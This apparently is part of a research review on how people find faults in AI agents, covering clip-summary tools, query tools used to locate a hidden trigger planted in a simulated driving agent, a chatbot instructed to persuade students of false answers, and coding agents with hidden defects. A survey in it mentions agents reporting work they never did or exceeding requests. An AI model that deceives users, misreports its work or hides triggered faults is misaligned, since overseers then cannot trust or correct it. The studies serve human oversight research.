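Questioning an agent probably helps people test a suspicion about what triggers its faults. Whether it helps them form the right suspicion is less clear, and watching a few well-chosen clips may work just as well. Only one experiment appears to have compared the two, with 13 participants who already knew that the agent was faulty. More evidence exists on watching alone, and it suggests that people's impression of an agent depends heavily on which clips they see, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether the impression is right.

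Most of the operators described so far supervised machines that follow rules written by engineers. The agents in these studies learned by trial and error, so nobody wrote down what they should do in each situation. They play simple games or drive simulated cars, and none is a language-model agent.

### Choosing what to watch

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward. The result is a *policy*, which assigns an action to every situation. The policy is often a neural network, which people can't read as a list of rules, so even a designer who knows exactly which behaviour earned a reward may not know what the agent will do.

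People can look for an agent's faults by watching it, but most of what it does is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018) give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their method, HIGHLIGHTS, picks short clips from simulated runs.

The method uses numbers that many such agents calculate anyway. For each action available in a situation, the agent estimates the *expected return*, the total future reward that should follow from taking it. HIGHLIGHTS then scores the situation by how much the choice of action matters:

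importance = highest expected return − lowest expected return

Suppose a simulated car can do three things, with these expected returns:

| Situation | Keep going | Change lane | Brake | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 50 | 49 | 46 | 4 |
| Slow car close ahead | 5 | 48 | 40 | 43 |
| Another car alongside | 47 | 2 | 45 | 45 |

HIGHLIGHTS would leave out the empty road if it had room for only two clips. Each clip includes some of what came before and after the important moment, because people can learn little from a single frame.

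The car alongside scores highest only because changing lanes would cause a crash, which even a mediocre driver would avoid. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a similar example from a small Pac-Man game, where the formula picks moments when Pac-Man is right next to food and hardly needs guidance. Some later work, including *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), subtracts the second-highest return instead of the lowest. By that measure, the slow car scores 8, the car alongside 2 and the empty road 1. *I Don't Think So* (2021) instead shows moments when two agents would act differently, which could help someone compare a new version of an agent with the old one.

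A more serious problem for finding faults is that the scores come from the agent itself. Suppose the agent never learned that hitting a slow car is bad, and its expected returns in the second row are 47, 48 and 46. The importance drops to 2, so the viewer never sees the clip of the car about to crash. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognize the situations that people would consider important.

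### What viewers learn from selected clips

Amir and Amir tested their method, HIGHLIGHTS, with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose which should play on their behalf. They received a bonus for picking the better one. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

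The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, a comparison that should have been easy. The best agent took more risks early on, and viewers often mistook this for bad play. An operator who watches a new machine for only its first few minutes could make the same mistake.

In a second experiment, with 48 people, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar clips helped viewers tell the two weakest agents apart. Many viewers mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. When people in the first experiment compared the agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games, HIGHLIGHTS clips made them more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't realize how much a short summary leaves out.

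#### Good moments, bad moments or both

A viewer can pick the better player without knowing what is wrong with the other one. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to studying faults by giving two of their three agents a specific weakness. The agents played Frogger, in which the player moves frogs across a road and then over a river on floating logs. The table shows how the agents did in 2,000 test games.

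| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Sees cars from too far away | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Trained with a 50-fold penalty for drowning | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The researchers made 11 kinds of video, including clips of the agents' most favourable moments, their least favourable ones, common situations, rare situations and various mixtures. They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who had each seen six kinds of video. The viewers thought the agents were human players, and judged where each one spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall.

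Showing only good or only bad moments misled people. Those who saw only the least favourable moments underestimated the well-tuned agent and thought the three agents had similar limitations. Clips of only favourable moments gave viewers a poor understanding of the agent that saw cars from too far away. A mixture of common and rare situations worked better, but a video with one clip of every type left viewers with inaccurate impressions and the least confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people.

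None of the 11 methods clearly showed what was wrong with the agent trained to avoid drowning. The agent would not jump onto the logs, so it waited by the river until a car hit it or it ran out of moves. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere.

The scoring may partly explain this poor result. The researchers compared viewers' answers about where the agent needed practice with the number of deaths in each part of the game, and this agent never died in the river. A viewer who correctly said that it needed practice at the river would have lost marks. Such a fault can also be hard to find by watching, because the agent's problem with the river led to deaths on or near the road.

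#### How people fill in the gaps

People who watch an agent have to guess what it would do in situations they haven't seen. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), 147 people studied examples of an agent's choices and then predicted nine more. People can make such predictions in at least two ways. They can find the most similar example and expect the same action, or they can work out what the agent is trying to achieve and which action would achieve it in the new situation.

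Whether people matched similar cases or reasoned from a goal depended on the task. When the agent chose drugs for a simulated HIV patient, with the names of the disease and drugs disguised, 78% described matching similar cases and only one person described reasoning from a goal. When the agent moved around a grid of coloured squares, 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described matching. The remaining answers were too vague to classify.

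The researchers had used a computer to choose examples that suited either matching or inferring goals. In the drug task, people who received examples suited to matching predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for the others and the 25% expected from guessing. In the grid task, the choice of examples made no difference, but people who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described matching and the 20% expected from guessing.

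This matters for finding faults because someone who knows the agent's goal can notice an action that doesn't serve it, even in an unfamiliar situation, where someone who only matches cases has little basis for judgment. However, people who infer goals may simply be better at such tasks. Lage and colleagues did not assign participants to a way of reasoning, and they had to rely on participants' own accounts of how they reasoned.

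#### Reading a description instead

A written description could spare viewers some of this guesswork. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model read text records of 50 runs by each agent and summarize that agent's behaviour. Of 192 people who saw both the summaries and HIGHLIGHTS videos, about three quarters thought the text was better for understanding the agent.

Each person then saw one type of summary and chose which of three short videos showed the agent it described. Those given the text were not significantly more accurate for any of the three agents, though they were significantly more confident for one. Most points in the summaries matched what experts saw in the agents' behaviour, but an operator who only reads the text cannot tell which points did not.

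### Asking to see particular situations

With all of these methods, someone else decides what the operator sees. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) describes a tool that lets the user decide, and a longer paper also called *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) gives more detail. The user specifies in drop-down menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The tool then finds matching clips in a library of recorded runs.

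In a simulated motorway, for instance, a user could ask for clips in which the agent's car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The tool translates the request into a formula in temporal logic, a language for describing the order of events:

(start ∧ c) ∧ X(c U end)

Here *c* is the condition that has to hold, "being behind another car". The formula requires the first frame to match the start and satisfy *c*. X means "from the next frame", and U means "until", so *c* must then hold until the end condition does. The program reads a recording forwards until it reaches the end of a matching clip, then backwards to find where the clip starts.

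Using the tool is a form of probing, because the user chooses evidence to answer a question. The user doesn't drive the car, so manual control can't explain any benefit, though it could have in the cursor experiment.

ASQ-IT allows only a limited form of probing, because its users can only retrieve situations that have already occurred in the recordings. A pilot who lets go of the control column, by contrast, creates a new situation and sees what the aircraft does.

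The menus also restrict what users can ask. In early tests, people wrote requests in their own words, but requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" were too vague for the program. The menus were easier to use correctly. After about ten minutes of training, 40 people recruited online answered six multiple-choice questions about matching queries to clips or descriptions, and about 90% of answers were correct on four of the six. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the condition on the middle of the clip.

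### Searching for a hidden trigger

Amitai and colleagues then tested whether queries help people find a fault. They combined two driving policies into one agent, which drove normally until a particular situation triggered a switch to the second policy. Participants had to identify the trigger. The 2023 and 2025 papers appear to report the same experiment, since the number, sex and average age of the participants are identical.

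The 13 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used the query tool, which displayed up to four clips at a time for each query. The other five could page through 40 HIGHLIGHTS clips, ordered by importance. Everyone thought aloud while the first author watched, and sessions lasted 45 minutes on average. The papers don't compare how long the two groups took.

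In the first task, the agent began to favour the top lane after a trigger, which participants had to identify from four options. All eight people with the query tool found it. They asked for clips of each option in turn, and six found the answer obvious as soon as they reached the right one. The people with HIGHLIGHTS clips had to wait for the options to appear. Most tried to match each clip to an option, and they largely based their answers on the trigger they had seen most often. The papers report no success rate for this group on this task.

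In the second task, everyone watched the same two videos of a different agent. They learned that it started trying to hit other cars, and suggested what might trigger this. The actual trigger was the agent being in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen. In the third task, they used their clips or queries to check their ideas, then chose a final answer. The researchers gave 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for listing it among several guesses, 1 for a partly correct answer and 0 for an unrelated one.

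| | Query tool (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among the first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Clips watched while checking, average (range) | 30 (8–72) | 47 (18–108) |

The query group started with worse guesses but ended with better answers. They made an average of 6.4 queries each while checking. One participant first asked for clips with the agent in lane 2 above another car, and saw it lose control. The participant then tested each half of the suspected trigger separately, first asking for clips of the agent above a car in other lanes, then checking whether lane 2 was enough by itself. After seven queries and 28 clips, this person settled on the exact trigger. Another began with a wrong theory about speed and found the answer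 after nine queries and 72 clips.

The HIGHLIGHTS group could not run such checks. Three of the five had the right trigger among their first guesses but abandoned it for a broader, partly correct guess. To rule out the broader guess, they needed to see the agent driving normally while above a car in another lane. They complained that the clips lacked variety and often showed moments close to a crash without the events that led to it. This weakness is predictable because the importance formula favours moments when a crash is near, regardless of when the trigger occurred.

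#### Mistakes that queries allow

Users can also mislead themselves with a badly chosen query. In the first task, the participant who later carefully tested the two halves of the trigger set lane 1 as the end of the clip, to see whether the agent could get there. The experimenter had to explain that this query would never show the agent failing, because the tool returns only clips that match. The clips therefore couldn't show how often the agent normally ends up in lane 1. To find out what follows a suspected trigger, the user has to specify the start and leave the end open.

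### How much does the experiment prove?

The difference in final answers, four out of eight against one out of five, could easily be due to chance. If the two tools were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of queries would still occur about one time in three.

The query group's scores rose by an average of 0.9 points while the others' fell by 0.6, but the scoring exaggerates this difference. A person who listed the exact trigger among several guesses got 2 points, and then had to pick one final answer, which could earn 3, 1 or 0 but not 2. Three of the five people with HIGHLIGHTS clips had 2 points for this reason, compared with one of the eight with queries, so the HIGHLIGHTS group had more to lose.

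The tool was also well suited to finding this fault, because the trigger combined a lane and a position relative to another car, and both were on the menus. The menus for the start of a clip allow only 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so a user could check them all by watching about 100 clips. But if the fault depended on the whole course of events, the user would have 30,000 possible queries to consider, and the Frogger version of the tool allows almost 11 billion. A fault that depended on speed would be even harder to find, because the motorway menus didn't include speed.

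HIGHLIGHTS was also a weak baseline for this task, since its designers built it to convey an agent's abilities, not to isolate the cause of a fault. A fairer test would add a yoked group, who watch the clips that another person's queries produced. Yoked observers in the puck experiment did worse than the people they watched, so there is some reason to expect that choosing the clips helps more than just seeing them.

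Everyone in the experiment knew that there was a fault, and in the last two tasks they knew what it looked like. So the experiment tested diagnosis more than detection. It included no agents without faults, so it can't show whether people who ask questions raise more false alarms. It also measured what people could find while using their tool, not what they had learned. To measure learning, the researchers could have taken both tools away afterwards and had everyone monitor a new run of the agent live.

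Amitai and colleagues suggest that people start with HIGHLIGHTS clips to get a general idea of an agent, then use queries to explore specific behaviour. This seems sensible given the two groups' results, although nobody in the experiment used the tools in that order. For someone looking for faults, the studies of clip selection suggest starting with a mixture of common and rare situations, because the moments an agent scores as important may not include those it has misjudged.

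## Does using AI tools teach people to catch their mistakes?

Ordinary use probably teaches people little about catching an AI tool's mistakes, because wrong answers look much like right ones and often nobody points them out. Students who learned the right answer after each conversation with a chatbot came to trust an always-wrong chatbot much less than an always-right one, but when they didn't learn the answers, the two chatbots persuaded them equally often. Among people working with a coding agent, more skilled programmers were better at catching hidden defects, but those who had used such agents a lot were not.

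These AI tools run on *language models*, programs trained on large amounts of text to write text or code. Someone can use a faulty assistant for months and gain very little experience with its failures if they never find out which answers were false.

### A chatbot that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 hard two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got only about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". In the first three experiments, the advisor was a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

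In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right for some students and always wrong for others. It agreed with the student's own answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every student, and the researchers recorded who switched to its answer.

| Students who switched in the fifth conversation | After an always-right chatbot | After an always-wrong chatbot |
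|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with right answers revealed | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with right answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most informative, because the researchers randomly assigned students to learn the right answers or not. The students all had the same role in the fifth conversation and differed only in what had happened before it, so that conversation tested learning. The fifth question was also one that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, so every switch was a mistake. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

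Feedback taught the students how much to trust the chatbot, but not how to recognize a false claim. Among those who had seen it proved right four times, 67% switched from a correct answer to a false one, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback on the same chatbot. A good record can leave people unprepared for the first error, as it did the Berlin students whose aid had always diagnosed faults correctly.

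In signal detection terms, rejecting a false answer is a hit and rejecting a true one is a false alarm. In the fifth conversation of the first experiment, students rejected 18% of the false answers and 24% of the true ones. This gives a d′ of about −0.2, which also indicates that they could not tell false answers from true ones.

Those were the questions each student had been least sure about. Students did better in their first conversation, which was about something they had felt confident of. When the chatbot disagreed with them in that conversation, they rejected 43% of its false answers and 16% of its true ones in the first two experiments combined, for a d′ of about 0.8. They could therefore recognize some false claims before they had any experience with the chatbot, and this ability did not grow over the next three conversations.

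The students without feedback noticed some difference between the chatbots. On a seven-point scale of how often the advisor said things that were wrong, they rated the always-right chatbot 3.0 on average and the always-wrong one 4.0. But this did not make them less likely to follow the always-wrong chatbot's advice.

The experiments probably overstate how misleading an ordinary assistant is, since this one was told to persuade and allowed to lie. They also gave students very little experience with it: in the first experiment, conversations averaged little more than a minute. Someone who uses the same assistant for months might catch it contradicting itself. But Jones and colleagues note that people mostly consult such tools about things they don't already know, and may find out late, or never, how the advice turned out.

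### How often do people get feedback?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed 74 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. Only 10 told participants the right answers during the task, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't. The typical experiment had 30 trials in one session, with no practice.

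The researchers tested whether a person and a machine together did better than the better of the two alone. They measured the difference in standard deviations, where a positive number means the combination did better.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

The bottom row suggests that an AI's explanations help people only if they can find out which explanations led to right answers. Without feedback, a plausible explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. But only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and the 95% interval for the difference in that row runs from zero to 0.94. The studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not correct for. The comparison also does not measure fault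 detection directly, because a team can improve without it if the person learns to defer to a better machine.

People can also get feedback by watching someone else use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They predicted the result of each attempt, then bid for chances to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it got right.

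Average bids for a chance to use the tool fell from 27 cents after people watched it make one error in ten to 24 cents after three errors and 21 after five. So people learned from watching, but they adjusted too little. If the tool succeeds as often as it did in the demonstration, the chance to use it is worth about 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6. Some people may have bid low after one error because they doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool.

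Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people from using the tool more than errors on complicated ones, because a tool that fails at easy things is hard to predict. The bids did not differ significantly (23 and 25 cents). The average bid measures how much people relied on the tool, so it can't show whether they would have spotted a faulty diagram.

### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

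Programmers can probe code by testing it with inputs they choose, instead of waiting for someone to say whether it is right. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the compulsory tests in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

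One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds. The agent's code ignored the refunds. If a customer pays 50 dollars and gets 50 back, the total should be zero, but this code gives 50. Anyone who tried that example would see the defect, but someone who tested only a cancelled charge, which is also a sensible test, would miss it.

The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 attempts with a hidden defect.

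| Step | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. The largest drop came between the first two steps. In 23 attempts, people only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. The people who used ASQ-IT to question a simulated driver knew that the driver was faulty and roughly how, whereas these programmers had to think of what might be wrong before they could test for it.

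In five attempts, people could see the evidence but didn't understand what it meant, much like the Berlin students who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

People's confidence did not indicate whether they had caught a defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading the code or thinking about it.

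#### Did experience help?

People who said they often used agentic tools were no more likely to fix the hidden defects than people who used them less. But the share of defects fixed rose with skill in Python, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. As in the air traffic control experiments, this pattern may only mean that able or careful people are good at both doing a task and checking it. The study also included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

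But if people catch errors through their skill at the job, a tool that lets that skill fade would make its own mistakes harder to catch. The colonoscopy study raised the same worry about doctors. One AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand said her coding skills were "getting rusty because I generate everything from AI".

Feedback seems to have helped these people too. After the researchers showed them how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks led them to the defect. This is some of the best evidence that people can learn to catch a language model's mistakes rather than just trust it less. However, everyone saw their results, so practice with the tasks could explain part of the gain. The main score also doesn't count false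 alarms on correct code.

The researchers thought that a visible failure made people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when they had done a task with correct code in between. If the extra care had simply worn off, people should have gone back to fixing 39% of defects, as they had before any visible failure, or about four of the 11. That they fixed only one suggests that chance or the choice of tasks also played a part. The 11 attempts came from six people. In Berlin, by contrast, students who had met one wrong diagnosis were still checking more two hours later.

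### Teaching people where a model fails

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried teaching people the weaknesses of a language model that answered exam questions, instead of leaving them to discover those weaknesses themselves. People who had the lesson did no better when they then answered questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

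They first asked whether the model's mistakes had any pattern worth teaching. They sorted test questions by subject and calculated two numbers for each group:

coverage = wrong answers in the group / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If it gets 40 of 100 geometry questions wrong, geometry has a coverage of 20% (40 of the 200 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (40 wrong answers to 60 right ones). If it gets 30 of 300 history questions wrong, history has a coverage of 15% but an error ratio of only 0.11, so a warning about history would mostly make people distrust correct answers. The researchers looked for groups of questions with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that at least one in three answers was wrong.

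On a set of school mathematics problems, the older model GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which together covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which covered 11%. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to sum up in a few rules.

A program then has to find and describe the patterns without the subject labels. Stringham and colleagues scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 by how closely they matched the known patterns. The method from the 2023 study never averaged above 3.25. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases, with averages up to about 4.5. Poor descriptions may be one reason the earlier lesson failed.

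The other reason may be what the earlier study measured. Someone who learns that a model is bad at statistics may still follow its answer if they know even less statistics themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses from the same descriptions used in 2023, and went through the 20 questions again.

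Eighteen of the 20 became more accurate, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the gain was very uneven. Accuracy rose in ten groups of questions, stayed the same in one and fell in four. (One of the ten was a group of questions that fitted none of the taught patterns, so only nine were actual subjects.)

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 13% | 87% |
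| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lesson had named nearly all the subjects in which people improved. In the four subjects where they got worse, they seem to have applied the lesson's descriptions to questions that didn't really fit. People who experienced failures in Berlin learned too narrow a lesson, whereas these people applied theirs too broadly. A rule about where a model fails helps only people who can tell which questions it covers.

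The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same questions twice. It also tested people before they saw any answer from the model, so it measured whether they could decide not to ask, which is a useful skill but different from noticing that an answer is wrong.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

People may notice an error without acting on it, or miss one without being harmed. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 experienced teachers rate teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points out of five. The teachers said how much they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own.

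The teachers disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, meaning they could tell correct scores from incorrect ones moderately well. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. The teachers had no feedback or training, so these results measure how well they caught errors when they saw them.

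The teachers seldom changed their own ratings. They revised 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without changing their rating, but a teacher who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to change their rating. The planted errors hardly affected the teachers' ratings, even though the teachers missed more than half of them. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings.

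The drawback was that they also ignored much of the AI's good advice. Their habit of leaving their own ratings alone protected them whether or not they had noticed anything, so the number of bad outcomes is a poor measure of detection. In the programming study, the agent's code went ahead unless somebody stopped it, so a missed defect did become a mistake.

### What experienced users say about failures

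Long-term users might have learned things that an hour in a laboratory can't show. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about 23 kinds of failure, such as reporting work the agent never did or going beyond what the user asked for. Each person read roughly five of these and rated how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice.

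People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They also rated it less serious and were more willing to keep using agents.

These are ratings of written scenarios, and nobody had to find a failure. Experience may well teach people the signs to look for, but the ratings could differ even if people had learned nothing, because they can only report the failures they noticed. If an agent deceived two users and only one caught it, that user would say that such failures happen and are noticeable, while the other would say that it had never happened. Hindsight could also make a failure seem more obvious than it was.

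The survey gives other reasons to doubt that experience reliably teaches people to catch mistakes. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example of a failure, only 36 of the 73 respondents could describe a specific one. The failures that people considered most serious were also those they expected to be hardest to notice, so everyday use may teach people mainly about minor mistakes.

Some users had changed their habits. One had learned to check an agent's changes line by line instead of relying on its summary. People who had experienced a failure were more likely to suggest checking by hand or giving clearer instructions, while those who had only imagined one more often suggested restricting what the agent is allowed to do.

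### Does checking an AI's answers build skill?

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly through the checks they make themselves. The theory covers training in which a person reads a claim and the evidence for it, an AI gives its verdict, the person answers, and then someone other than the AI explains the correct answer.

Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, and the only trial was on athletes. The AI correctly says the evidence is insufficient. A trainee who only has to give a verdict can copy the AI's answer, but one who has to say what change to the trial would make the evidence sufficient must work out that it tested the wrong people. According to Trattner, the second trainee learns far more from the explanation that both read afterwards.

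When a task can be copied, people check more if they doubt the AI. The theory describes their belief in its reliability as

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + right verdicts seen) / (κ + verdicts seen)

where κ is the number of verdicts that the initial statement is worth to them. If someone hears that an AI is right 80% of the time, gives this the weight of 10 verdicts, and then sees 10 right verdicts in a row, the result is (8 + 10)/20, or 90%. So a warning loses its force as the AI keeps being right, while real errors keep the doubt alive.

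Trattner simulated what this would mean for people's accuracy without the AI, 90 days after practice.

| Kind of practice | Claims people check | Later gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Can copy an AI they believe is always right | 16% | (baseline) |
| Can copy an AI that never errs, but have heard that it does | 40% | 2.4 points |
| Can copy an AI that does err | 57% | 3.6 points |
| Can't answer without checking | 100% | 5.8 points |

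If this theory is right, people can learn less from a perfectly accurate assistant than from one that makes mistakes. Its most distinctive prediction is that a warning makes no difference once the task forces people to check, because they learn the same amount from a check whatever prompted it. A rival view is that doubt also makes people check more deeply, so a warning should still help a little.

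Nobody has tested the theory on people. The order of the rows follows from its assumptions, and the sizes of the predicted gains depend on numbers that Trattner had to choose. He calculates that a convincing test of the prediction about warnings would need about 530 people in each group. He considers the benefit of a warning alone the riskiest of the predicted gains, because the Berlin experiments found that being told about failures had less effect than experiencing them.

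The theory also doesn't cover most everyday use, in which no one supplies the correct explanation. Under the theory, a check counts only if the person examines the right thing, and the programmers often failed to do that.

### How these mistakes differ from faults in a control system

The faulty cursor in the Illinois experiments moved differently from a normal one, but a false sentence from a chatbot can read exactly like a true one. To notice the error, a person usually needs to know the subject or have another source to compare it with. An internal model of how the chatbot normally behaves is much less useful than one of an aircraft. This may be why skill in Python, but not experience with agents, predicted who caught the agent's defects.

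A chatbot can also persuade people to accept its mistake. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of students who had a conversation with the chatbot switched to its wrong answer in the final trial, compared with 17% of those who got only a message stating the answer. The effect resembles masking, except that the chatbot leaves the error in place and gives reasons to believe it.

A pilot can gather evidence of an engine failure over time because the engine stays failed. A language model, however, may get one question wrong and the next one right, so evidence of a fault often doesn't build up. People who wait for more signs will already have acted on the wrong answer.

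Unlike an autopilot, a language model can be asked to explain or check its own work, but its reply may be wrong for the same reason as its first output. Several of the programmers asked the agent to write its own tests, which helped only if they understood what the tests covered. Running code on an example with a known answer is a much better check, because the result doesn't depend on the agent's own assessment of the code. Many uses of AI, such as summarizing a report or giving medical advice, have no equally quick test.

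Finally, the lessons may become outdated when the model changes. A pilot who learns how one aircraft behaves can use that knowledge for years, but the patterns that Stringham and colleagues taught were specific to GPT-3.5. A user who still avoided the same subjects with a newer model could reject good answers there and trust wrong answers elsewhere.
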